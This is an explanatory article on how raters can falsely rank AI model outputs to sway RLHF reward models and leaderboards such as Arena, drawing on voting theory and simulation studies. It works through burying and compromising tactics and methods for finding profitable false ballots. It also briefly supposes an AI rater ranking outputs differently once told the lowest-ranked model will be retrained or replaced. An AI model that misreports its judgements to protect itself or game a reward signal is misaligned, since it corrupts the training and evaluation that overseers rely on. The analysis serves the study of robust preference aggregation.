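# Strategic misreporting by raters who rank three or more model outputs

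## How outputs are ranked and what the rankings decide

Many requests to AI models have no single right answer, such as requests for a summary, a web page design or advice before a difficult conversation. No program can check these outputs the way it checks a sum, so developers ask raters to compare several outputs for the same prompt. A rater may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a public website or another AI model. A counting rule then combines the raters' reports into one result, such as a winner, a league table or a score for every output.

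The result reflects the raters' judgement only if they rank the outputs honestly, meaning in line with their own view of which are better. A rater who cares about the result may do better with a false ranking. With two outputs, the only false ranking puts the one the rater likes less first, which can hardly help. With three or more, the rater can keep their favourite first and put the output most likely to beat it last, even if they think other outputs are worse. A strategic misreport is a false ranking submitted to change the result.

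### What the reports decide

The most far-reaching use of rankings is in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these examples. Contractors also ranked several outputs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, which gives any output a single score meant to predict how much the contractors would like it. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

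Training on the contractors' rankings had a large effect. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. During the final optimisation, the reward model scores outputs in place of the contractors, so a distortion in their rankings can spread to prompts that no rater ever saw.

Public leaderboards also use raters' reports to rank models. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It shows each visitor two anonymous answers and asks which is better. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a place, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM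 Evaluation*. Arena then ranks the models by score, with no ties. Beside each rank it prints a spread, the best and worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows. When two models have nearly equal scores, a small shift in votes can swap their ranks.

The third use is picking the best of several answers. A system generates, say, eight answers to one question, a rater or a reward model selects one, and the user sees only that one. A single report can decide the result here, whereas on Arena it is one among thousands. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole sets of answers. It models users with fixed rankings as judging each set by the answer they like best in it.

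These uses overlap. In October 2026 Arena described a method for training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rewards based on written criteria. One of the resulting models reached second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. A visitor's vote between two pictures may therefore also help train a model that later appears on the leaderboard.

### What raters submit

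The simplest report is a choice between two outputs. Some interfaces add a tie button, and others ask how much better the winner is. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of Anthropic's early work on Claude, which used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so raters had to favor one output.

A score, unlike a ranking, rates one output on its own. The InstructGPT contractors scored outputs for quality from 1 to 7 when they evaluated the finished models. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is a score with only two values.

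In a full ranking, the rater orders K outputs from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues used this format, with K between 4 and 9, to gather comparisons faster. Each ranking gives a preference for all K(K−1)/2 pairs of outputs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ordering five outputs is faster than judging all ten pairs separately, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but one false ranking also puts many false pairs into the data at once.

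InstructGPT's format is no longer typical. Lambert reports that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices, reduced to one "chosen" and one "rejected" output, and keeps scores as supplementary data. Image generators are the exception, because their interfaces usually let the user pick one picture out of several. Software can turn such a pick into pairs too. *Model Arena*, part of the annotation tool Potato, counts a pick alone as a win over every other output in the run. A pick from four outputs therefore produces three pairs and leaves the order of the three losers unknown. The rater can keep a rival output out of first place but can't rank it below the others.

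Leaderboards show much the same pattern. Arena builds most of its rankings from votes between two answers. Its newer ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, replaces these votes with signals measured in real sessions, such as task success and recovery from tool errors.

At least two leaderboards collect rankings of more than two outputs. DesignArena's *Methodology* describes a tournament in which each voter sees the work of four models. The voter judges two pairs, then compares the winners with each other and the losers with each other, and a fifth vote completes the order from first to fourth. Four models make six pairs, so five votes always leave at least one pair that the voter doesn't judge directly. K-Sort Arena, a leaderboard for image and video generators, lets users either rank K outputs or pick the best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued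 in *K-Sort Arena* that comparing several outputs at once suits images better than text because viewers can take in several images at a glance. In their simulations, the rankings stabilized 16.3 times faster than under Elo, the pairwise rating system borrowed from chess. The simulated voters chose according to each model's preset ability plus noise, so this result measures efficiency among honest voters and doesn't show what strategic voters would do.

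### From rankings to scores

Most reward models and leaderboards rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each output, or each AI model on a leaderboard, has a score r. The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Defining strength as w = exp(r) simplifies the formula to w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). If outputs A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 3/5, A beats C with probability 3/4, and B beats C with probability 2/3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Arena, then called LMArena, published the code that does this for its leaderboards. DesignArena converts strength into a rating of 400 × log₁₀(w), so a strength ratio of three to one is a gap of about 191 points.

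The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three outputs,

P(A, then B, then C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

With the strengths above, the order A, then B, then C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes.

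A developer who has full rankings can fit Plackett–Luce to them directly or break them into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which concerns reward models for robots, breaking rankings into pairs keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking. The small example shows this loss. If the three pairs were independent votes, the order A, B, C would have probability 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.30 instead of 0.33, and the probabilities of all six possible orders would add up to only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the probability of circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no single ranking can contain.

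Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs. For each pair, their training procedure raised the reward model's score for the higher-ranked output relative to the lower-ranked one. It averaged over all the pairs from a prompt, so a ranking of nine outputs had no more total weight than a ranking of four.

This process accepts false rankings quite easily. Suppose a rater's honest order is A, B, C, D, but the rater reports A, C, D, B. Four of the six pairs still match the honest order, and A still wins all three comparisons. B, which honestly wins two and loses one, now loses all three. With nine outputs, moving the second-best to the bottom reverses seven of the 36 pairs. Fitting scores to pooled pairs is closely related to the Borda count, which gives points by position and adds them up. Burying a rival, or ranking it falsely low, is an old tactic under that rule.

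Asking raters to compare only two outputs at a time does not remove the incentive to misreport. Each vote on Arena compares two answers, but Arena combines the votes into one ranking of many models. A voter who wants model A on top may therefore have a reason to vote against model B even when A is not in the comparison. The incentive depends on the number of possible results, which can be far larger than the number of outputs on the screen.

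### What counts as strategic misreporting

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) formally define strategic misreporting. Each rater has a true reward function, which assigns a value to every output. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those true values, so even honest choices involve some chance. A strategic rater chooses as if the values were different, picking false values to make the final trained model better by the true ones. The definition applies to the rater's whole pattern of choices rather than to single labels, so that merely correcting a noisy label afterwards does not count as manipulation.

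A rater's report can look wrong for reasons other than strategy. The rater may make a mistake, such as preferring a fluent answer without noticing that its facts are false. A tired or careless rater may click nearly at random. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists habit, fatigue, context and strategy as reasons why behaviour may not reveal what people prefer.

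Honest disagreement is common too. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is not evidence that their disagreements were dishonest. A fixed bias, such as a consistent preference for long answers, can damage a reward model as much as strategic misreporting does, but a rater with that bias is reporting their preference faithfully.

Deliberate sabotage overlaps with strategic misreporting, but they are not the same. Researchers who study corrupted data typically assume that an attacker has altered some fraction of the labels, and they examine how much damage a training method can withstand. The attacker need not have any view about which outputs are better. Because a strategic rater does have one, changing the counting rule can change what that rater reports.

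That gives a usable test. A report is strategic if it changes with the stakes, the counting rule or the other reports while the outputs and the rater's view of them stay the same. Return to the rater whose honest order is A, B, C, D:

- When nothing depends on the report, the rater submits A, B, C, D.
- When a Borda count will decide which model the developer releases, the rater submits A, C, D, B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, this widens A's lead over B on that ballot from one point to three.
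- Under plurality, where only first places count, the rater goes back to A, B, C, D, because burying B would achieve nothing.

A rater who puts B last all three times probably just dislikes B.

A ranking that changes with the rater's incentives shows strategic misreporting only if the rater's view of the outputs has stayed the same. Higher pay may lead a careless annotator to read the outputs properly, which will change the ranking without any strategy. Someone who sees other people's rankings may notice a mistake and sincerely change their mind. To rule out such cases, a researcher needs separate evidence of what the rater thinks. A laboratory experiment can provide it by assigning each participant a payoff for every possible winner. Ordinary annotation records and leaderboard votes seldom contain such evidence, so an odd pattern in them rarely establishes whether a rater was strategic.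 The test can also miss real cases, since a rater who always faces the same incentive and misreports in the same way looks just like one with a fixed bias.

### Who might have a motive

Some raters care about what a model will tell other people. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of annotators who misreport to strengthen narratives they favour. Someone whose business depends on one model also has a reason to want it ranked first. A paid annotator may simply want a personal benefit. According to Stanford's chapter, annotators may label strategically if they believe that certain patterns of answers bring them better outcomes.

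A high Arena ranking brings a developer publicity and sales. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, and Arena has had no direct competitor since the rival site Yupp closed in March 2026. Arena's paid evaluation service, which sells developers detailed analyses of how their models perform, had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June. These stakes give a developer's staff or supporters an obvious reason to vote for its models. Arena also allows developers to test several anonymous versions of a model before release. Choosing among those versions may inflate a developer's results, even if every vote is honest.

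Developers have a motive to lower their competitors' rankings as well as to raise their own. Rank is relative, so a third-placed model moves up when the second-placed model's score falls below its own, even if its own score doesn't change. Arena and DesignArena both hide the models' names during voting, so a manipulator must first work out which model produced each answer.

The last group is automated raters, which are language models that score, compare or rank outputs. Developers use them because they are cheap and fast, but the outputs they judge may include their own or a rival model's. Many automated raters rank their own outputs higher than other raters do, a tendency known as self-preference. On its own, this is a fixed bias, since a model may simply favour the style it writes in. If the same model ranks the same outputs differently once its prompt states that the lowest-ranked model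 will be retrained or replaced, that change is evidence of strategy.

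## When a false ranking beats an honest one in voting theory

A rater has no reason to lie in a majority vote with only two possible results. Suppose a panel chooses between outputs A and B, and a tie goes to A. A rater can lie only by voting for the output they like less, which can't help their preferred output win. An honest vote is therefore at least as good as a false one however the others vote, so the rater doesn't need to guess their votes.

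Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *Strategic Manipulation in Elections*, call a counting rule strategyproof if no rater can ever get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking instead of an honest one while everyone else's rankings stay the same. Plurality and the Borda count both fail this test once a third output can win.

### Giving up on a hopeless favourite

Five raters rank three outputs under plurality, which counts only first places. Their honest rankings, in an example from Singh and de Raaij, are:

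| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | B | C | A |

B and C have two first places each and A has one. If ties go to B, B wins, which is the worst result for rater 1. Rater 1 can't make A win, but can report C, A, B. C then wins with three first places, so rater 1 gets their second choice instead of their last.

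Voting theorists call this tactic compromising, and people use it in political elections when they vote for the lesser evil. It works here only because B and C are tied. If two more raters put B first, B would lead C by four to two, and rater 1 could not change the winner.

### Burying a rival

The Borda count depends on the whole ranking, so raters can use a different tactic. In an example with three raters and four outputs, first through fourth place earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points.

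| | First (4) | Second (3) | Third (2) | Fourth (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | A | B | C | D |
| Rater 2 | B | A | C | D |
| Rater 3 | C | B | A | D |
| Rater 1, false | A | D | C | B |

With honest rankings, B wins with 10 points, ahead of A with 9, C with 8 and D with 3. Rater 1 prefers A but has already given it the maximum, so they can only help it by taking points from B. The false ranking moves two points from B to D, which is a safe place to put them because every rater honestly ranks D last. A then wins with 9 points, ahead of B and C with 8 each and D with 5.

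This is the only one of rater 1's 24 possible rankings that gives A an outright win. If rater 1 put C second instead of D, C would rise to 9 points and tie with A. Rater 1 therefore needs to know roughly how many points each output has from the other raters.

With that knowledge, finding the lie is easy. Singh and de Raaij describe a greedy procedure that puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any output that can take it without stopping the favourite from winning. Here, putting B or C second would stop the favourite from winning, so D goes second. C can then go third, which leaves B last. The procedure finds a winning lie for a single rater whenever one exists, under Borda, plurality and many other rules that give each output a score.

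The lie can also backfire. Suppose rater 2, who wants B to win, buries A in the same way by reporting B, D, C, A. B and C then tie on 8 points, with A and D on 7. The two raters' false reports may therefore make C the winner, although both honestly rank it third. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the 18th century, told critics it was "intended for honest men". Laboratory elections, covered later, test whether people in rater 1's position lie.

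### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable counting rule can remove these incentives. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking without ties from each of two or more raters and return one winner. If at least three outputs can win, such a rule is strategyproof (no rater can ever gain by misreporting) if and only if it is dictatorial (the winner is always one particular rater's favorite among the outputs that can win).

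Each condition has a precise meaning:

- Raters may hold and submit any ranking of the outputs. If the outputs have a structure that rules out some preferences, the theorem may not apply.
- The rankings alone determine a single winner, without chance. A rule that can end in a tie is incomplete until someone specifies how to break the tie.
- An output "can win" if it wins under at least one possible set of rankings. Any rule that selects an output when everyone ranks it first meets this condition for every output.
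- A rule is dictatorial if one fixed rater always gets their favourite among the outputs that can win, whatever the others submit.

A rule is not strategyproof if at least one rater could gain from a lie under at least one set of rankings. The theorem does not establish how often that happens or how much the rater gains.

Singh and de Raaij prove the theorem for rules that treat all outputs alike. An example with three raters and three outputs is enough to show the idea. The proof uses two facts about any strategyproof rule under which every output can win.

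The first fact is that, under a strategyproof rule, the winner stays the same when a rater changes their ranking without moving another output above it. Suppose A wins, and a rater then submits a new ranking in which everything that was below A is still below A. Suppose X now wins instead. If the rater originally ranked X above A, they gained by misreporting. If they originally ranked X below A, then X is also below A in the new ranking, and a rater who honestly held the new ranking could gain by submitting the old one. Either way the rule isn't strategyproof, so A must still win.

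Second, an output can't win if every rater ranks the same other output above it. This follows from the first fact, because that other output must win under some set of rankings.

Suppose the three raters' rankings form a cycle. The first ranks the outputs A, B, C; the second, B, C, A; and the third, C, A, B. The outputs are in symmetrical positions, so we can label the winner A.

1. Change the rankings to A, C, B; C, A, B; and C, A, B. Nothing that was below A has moved above it, so A still wins.
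2. Let rater 2 move A to the bottom and report C, B, A. Everyone now ranks C above B, so B can't win. If C won, rater 2 could have used this report as a profitable lie in step 1. A therefore still wins.
3. Let rater 3 make the same change. A wins again, for the same reason.

A now wins although two of the three raters put it last. By the first fact, A wins whenever rater 1 ranks it first, whatever the others submit. The rule treats all outputs alike, so the same is true of B and C, and rater 1 is therefore a dictator.

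Replacing rankings with another kind of report doesn't avoid the problem. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general theorem about "game forms", procedures in which each participant chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. Scoring from 1 to 7, giving a thumbs up or down, and clicking on one of two answers all count as actions. It isn't always clear what an honest score would be, so the theorem is about whether every rater has an action that is best whatever the others do. If a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, some rater with some set of preferences has no such action.

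### Why splitting rankings into pairs does not help

The theorem explains why raters still have an incentive to misreport when they see only two outputs at a time. Its condition concerns the number of results the whole procedure can produce, and a website that names the best of 50 models has 50 possible results.

In the Borda example, Rater 1 can make A win by voting falsely when raters judge pairs instead. Stanford's chapter on aggregation defines an output's Borda score as the number of times raters place it above another output, summed over all raters and rivals. If each of the three raters judges all six pairs honestly, B has 7 wins, A has 6, C has 5 and D has none. Each count equals the output's Borda total from the rankings minus one point per rater. Suppose Rater 1 casts three false votes: C over B, D over B, and D over C. B falls to 5 wins, C stays at 5, D rises to 2, and A wins with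 6.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these votes wouldn't remove the incentive. When every pair receives the same number of votes, the fitted scores rank the outputs in the same order as their win counts. Real datasets are rarely this balanced, and according to Stanford's chapter, showing some kinds of output more often changes the counting rule the fitted model implicitly follows. That changes which false rankings help a rater, but the procedure still has more than two possible results.

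Voting in pairs can give a dishonest rater more freedom than ranking, because separate votes can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Unless the interface rejects cycles, the rater can submit them as well as any false ranking.

### Rules that escape the theorem, and what they cost

One way to remove the incentive to lie is to use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two simple examples. In the first, someone draws one ballot at random and its first choice wins. Lying can't help a rater, because if their ballot is drawn they want their true favourite at the top, and if it isn't, the ballot has no effect. But the rule ignores everything in the rankings except the first choice on the drawn ballot. In the plurality example above, A would win with probability 1/5, although four of the five raters put it last.

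Gibbard's second example picks two options at random and decides between them by majority vote, using the rankings raters already submitted. In the Borda example, B would win with probability 1/2, A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. A false ranking could change the result only by making the option the rater likes less of the two win. The drawback is that a weak output wins whenever it is drawn against an even weaker one.

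Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules under which only one rater's ballot counts and rules under which only two fixed options can win. He thought such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a group to decide. Brandt, Lederer and Romen state two consequences in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. No strategyproof rule, even one that uses chance, always selects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. And if a strategyproof rule never selects an option that everyone ranks below the same other option, it amounts to drawing a rater at random and using that rater's first choice.

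Giving each training prompt to one randomly chosen annotator doesn't provide the same guarantee against misreporting as drawing a ballot from a hat, though the two are similar. A reward model pools all the answers, so each annotator's report also affects outputs on other people's prompts.

A second way to remove the incentive to misreport is to fix two options in advance and hold a majority vote. Raters can then be honest about those two, but no other output can win, and whoever picks the pair has a lot of power. If the raters choose the finalists, the incentive returns. In a two-round runoff, for example, a rater may vote falsely in the first round to give a favourite an easier opponent in the second.

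The third escape is to restrict the preferences raters can have. Suppose the outputs differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes an output less the further it is from that ideal. Voting theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Five raters have ideals of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, and the rule selects the median, 200. The rater who wants 400 words gains nothing by asking for 2,000, because the median stays at 200, and asking for less than 200 would make the result worse. If the rule selected the average instead, honest answers would give 310 words, and the same rater could raise the result to exactly 400 by asking for 850.

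The guarantee fails when a rater's preferences don't decline steadily away from a single favorite point on the line. Suppose three raters choose among answers of 50, 200 and 800 words. The first wants 50 and the second wants 200. The third likes the long answer best because it is thorough, then the short one because it is quick, and likes the medium one least. If the third rater honestly reports 800, the median is 200, their last choice. They can move the median to 50, their second choice, by falsely reporting 50.

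*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies rules that use only each rater's first choice, including the median. The median is among the most manipulable of these rules by an older criterion, which is based on how many kinds of preference could ever make a lie beneficial. But a rater needs considerable information about the other votes to exploit the median without risking a worse result, so it is much harder to exploit than the criterion alone suggests.

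Most model outputs differ in more than one way, so a single line rarely describes them well. Stanford's chapter covers an extension in which raters vote on each issue separately. This is strategyproof if a rater's view on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome on the others. According to the chapter, this condition is doubtful for helpfulness and harmlessness, since a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm. A later section covers an attempt to use medians when training on human preferences.

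### When the result is a whole league table

A leaderboard ranks all the models, so it has far more possible results than a contest for first place. Three models can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Whether a rater gains from a false ranking depends on what the rater wants from the leaderboard.

Someone who cares only about first place has the same opportunities to gain from a false ranking as in a vote that picks a single winner. There are more opportunities for someone who cares about one model's position, since even a supporter of the seventh-placed model can gain by pushing down the sixth.

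A rater may also want the whole table to match their own view. In the Borda example, the honest totals give the order B, A, C, D, while rater 1's own order is A, B, C, D. If rater 1 submits the false ranking, the totals put A first, B and C level, and D last. If the tie-break then favours B, the table matches rater 1's view exactly. If it favours C, one pair is out of order by that view, as with an honest ranking.

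Gibbard's general theorem applies here if each possible table counts as one result. It implies that a procedure with at least three possible tables and no dictator can't be strategyproof if raters might have any preferences among those tables. If all raters prefer tables closer to their own rankings, the range of preferences is much narrower, and the theorem alone doesn't rule out a strategyproof procedure.

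A related result, Arrow's theorem, helps explain why burying works on tables. If a rule turns rankings of three or more options into a complete order, has no dictator, and always respects unanimous preferences, its order of A and B must sometimes depend on where raters put other options. Burying exploits this dependence. In the example, rater 1 places A above B in both the honest and the false ranking, but changes their order in the table by moving C and D.

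### How often a false ranking could pay

Because every ordinary rule sometimes rewards lying, researchers compare how vulnerable the rules are. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) groups earlier work by whether it measures how hard a lie is to find, how much the liar gains, or how often a profitable lie exists. The three main simulation studies here each measure a different one of these, so their results can look contradictory to readers who assume they measure the same thing.

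*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) measured how often a group of voters could gain by misreporting their preferences. For each simulated election, it checked whether the voters who preferred some other option to the winner under honest voting could make that option win by changing their reports together. The preferences came from a spatial model, in which voters prefer options close to them, from a purely random model, and from 21,474 responses to American election surveys from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of elections that a group could manipulate.

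| Rule | Which option wins | Survey, 3 options | Survey, 6 options | Random, 3 options, 99 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare (instant runoff) | Last one left after repeatedly removing the option with fewest first places | 3.1% | 22.1% | 16.0% |
| Two-round runoff | Majority choice between the two with most first places | 3.0% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Minimax | The one whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest | 28.0% | 56.8% | 95.1% |
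| Plurality | Most first places | 28.9% | 69.6% | 95.1% |
| Borda | Most points by position | 55.3% | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| Approval | Most approvals, with any number allowed per rater | 57.8% | 88.2% | 98.6% |
| Range | Highest total score on a fixed scale | 58.7% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Coombs | Last one left after repeatedly removing the option with most last places | 65.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Hare did best overall, closely followed by the two-round runoff. Borda, Coombs, approval and range did worst. The results for approval and range depend on what counts as honest. Green-Armytage assumed that honest raters approve every option they like more than average and stretch their scores to fill the whole scale.

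In about 95% of the elections that a group could swing by misreporting, it could win by moving its preferred option to the top and the honest winner to the bottom. Under Hare, burying (ranking the honest winner lower) never works, because the count reaches a rater's lower choices only after removing the higher ones, but compromising (ranking another option higher) still can. Under Coombs, burying often works and compromising never does.

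Hare's advantage shrinks as the number of options grows. In a spatial model with 99 raters, the simple tactic worked against Hare in 2% of elections with three options and 71.5% with 30. With 30 options, it worked in practically every election under plurality, Borda, Coombs, approval and range. A leaderboard with dozens of models is closer to the 30-option case, so switching to Hare would not make it safe from an organised group.

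#### Do random preferences exaggerate the problem?

The random column looks alarming partly because the simulation makes every ranking equally likely, which gives all the options nearly equal support. The winner's lead is then tiny compared with the number of people who prefer another option. With 999 raters and three options, groups could manipulate every election under all the rules except Hare and the two-round runoff.

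Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, adds some agreement to the model. Each rater adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Under plurality with three options, the shared favourite's expected share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/3, and the expected share of raters who prefer a given rival is (1 − θ)/2. When the second share is larger, which happens when θ is below 1/7, those raters can make the rival win by all putting it first. In a large electorate, groups can almost always manipulate the result below that threshold and almost never above it. With m options the threshold is (m − 2)/(3m − 2), which rises with the number of options but never reaches 1/3. The Hare rule resists manipulation in a large electorate at any positive θ.

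Two raters in this model agree about a pair of options with probability (1 + θ²)/2. The InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a θ of about 0.67, far above the plurality threshold for any number of outputs. The comparison is rough, because real raters don't divide into those who follow one shared ranking and those who choose at random. But it suggests that assuming random preferences greatly exaggerates the opportunities for successful misreporting when some outputs are clearly better than others. The assumption is a better guide to close contests, such as those between neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard, where a dishonest rater would have most reason to misreport.

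Durand also tested the rules on Netflix ratings and on election data from FairVote. The rates of manipulability differed widely between the two datasets, but the order of the rules was largely the same. The comparison between rules in Green-Armytage's table is therefore more reliable than any single percentage in it. Durand left out approval and range voting, and the model's predictions for Coombs were less precise.

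#### Can manipulators find the right lie?

Even when false rankings would help a group of raters, the group may struggle to work out which ranking each member should submit. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's*, proved that this problem is NP-hard for two manipulators under Borda, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The greedy procedure described earlier works for one rater, but two raters must divide the points between them so that no rival gets too many.

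Finding the smallest group that can win by misreporting is NP-hard in the worst case, but typical cases turned out to be easy. The researchers' best shortcut, Average Fit, puts the favourite first on every false ballot. It then repeatedly picks the rival that can take the most points per ballot still to fill without overtaking the favourite, and gives it the largest available score within that limit. In about 32,500 elections with random preferences, the method found the smallest winning group 98.7% of the time. When the simulated raters tended to share rankings, it succeeded 99.7% of the time.

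These figures measure how often a program found the smallest group that could manipulate a Borda election, not the share of elections in which misreporting helps. That group averaged between 6 and 10 members when preferences were random and between 32 and 43 when raters tended to agree, so a manipulator who can calculate the right ballots still has to find enough people to submit them.

Davies and colleagues also studied the Nanson and Baldwin rules, which repeatedly remove options with low Borda scores. Under these rules, the problem is NP-hard even for one manipulator. In small elections with five options, Average Fit found the smallest group of manipulators 75% to 80% of the time, while under Borda it almost always did.

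In all these tests, the manipulators knew exactly how many points each option had from the honest ballots. A paid annotator who can't see anyone else's rankings knows far less than this, while a visitor to a public leaderboard comes much closer because the site publishes the current scores.

#### What if the rater knows only a little?

*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) drops the assumption of full knowledge. The researchers trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, each acting as one dishonest rater in an election with 5 to 21 raters and 3 to 6 options. Each network received the rater's own values for the options and one partial summary of everyone's honest preferences, such as each option's number of first places, the option that would win under honest reporting, or a "majority matrix" showing which option wins each pairwise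 contest. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured its average gain over honest reporting as a share of the gap between the rater's values for the best and worst options.

Borda was highly vulnerable even to poorly informed networks, and small networks could exploit it. Under two of the three preference models, sufficiently large networks could profit against all eight rules in the study using the majority matrix alone. First-place counts were much less useful. With six options, they were enough to exploit plurality and perhaps, very slightly, Borda.

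Hare was unusual in that a perfectly informed rater could exploit it quite profitably, but the networks mostly could not. Minimax and Split Cycle, a newer rule that also selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, were the least manipulable overall. In the spatial model, even the best networks failed to gain by misreporting under either rule.

These two rules are still not strategyproof, and the Borda example shows how a rater can manipulate them. With honest rankings, B beats every other output by majority and so wins under both rules. Rater 1's false ranking makes C beat B. Now A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by two votes to one, so B no longer wins outright and A could win on the tie-break. Holliday and colleagues suggest that such opportunities are rare and hard for a network to learn to exploit.

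Their results seem to conflict with Green-Armytage's, in which minimax was far more vulnerable than Hare. The results differ because the studies considered different kinds of manipulator. Green-Armytage counted the elections that a fully informed, coordinated group could change, whereas Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain for one poorly informed rater. Minimax looks like a good choice for a small panel that ranks outputs in private, where the main risk is a rater acting alone. Organised groups are a greater risk on a public leaderboard, and Hare resists them better as long as the number of options is small.

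The network study is limited because all the other simulated raters were honest and the partial information was always correct. The networks also trained on the same kinds of election they later faced, so they had more practice than most human raters get. Language models may not need that training, and a later section describes a benchmark that tests them as voters.

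## What one dishonest rater can do to a trained model in theory

Fitting a reward model is a way of counting votes, so what a dishonest rater can gain depends on which voting rule the fit resembles and how training uses the reward model's scores.

### Why a reward model behaves like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count. They measure an output's Borda count by its average win rate, the share of comparisons it would win if every rater compared it with every other output.

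Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derived an equation that makes the reason easy to see. Once the fit is complete, every output x satisfies

win rate of x in the data = λ × r(x) + win rate of x that the scores predict

Here r(x) is the output's score, and λ is a small positive number from a penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit. When two outputs have different scores, the higher-scoring one also has the higher predicted win rate, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives it better odds against any rival. Both terms on the right are larger for that output, so its win rate in the data must be larger too.

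*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven comparisons to blue's six, so standard training favours red even though most people rank blue first. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these choices, without the penalty, give red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

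Blue's supporters can change this by burying red, which means reporting blue, green, red:

| Reports | Red's wins | Blue's wins | Green's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| One supporter of blue buries red | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two supporters of blue bury red | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Red's supporters can't retaliate, because they already rank blue last.

A longer ranking lets one rater falsify more comparisons at once. Moving B from second to last of four, for example, reverses two of the six pairs. If ten raters rank the same four outputs, this lowers B's average win rate against the other three by 2/30, or about 6.7 percentage points. A's win rate stays the same, while C and D gain about 3.3 points each. The lie puts A first if A trailed B by less than 6.7 points and neither C nor D catches up with A.

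The proof of the Borda link assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any output. Real training data rarely meets these conditions. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that usually at most one rater labels each pair, and show that the fitted reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which orders outputs by the number of rivals they beat. The same happens if several raters label each pair and the developer replaces their labels with the majority's choice before fitting.

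Copeland is harder to manipulate than Borda in some cases. In the earlier example with three raters and four outputs, rater 1's lie made A the outright winner under Borda, but under Copeland the same lie only produces a tie between A, B and C. But if only one rater labels each pair, a dishonest rater decides the result of every pair they label.

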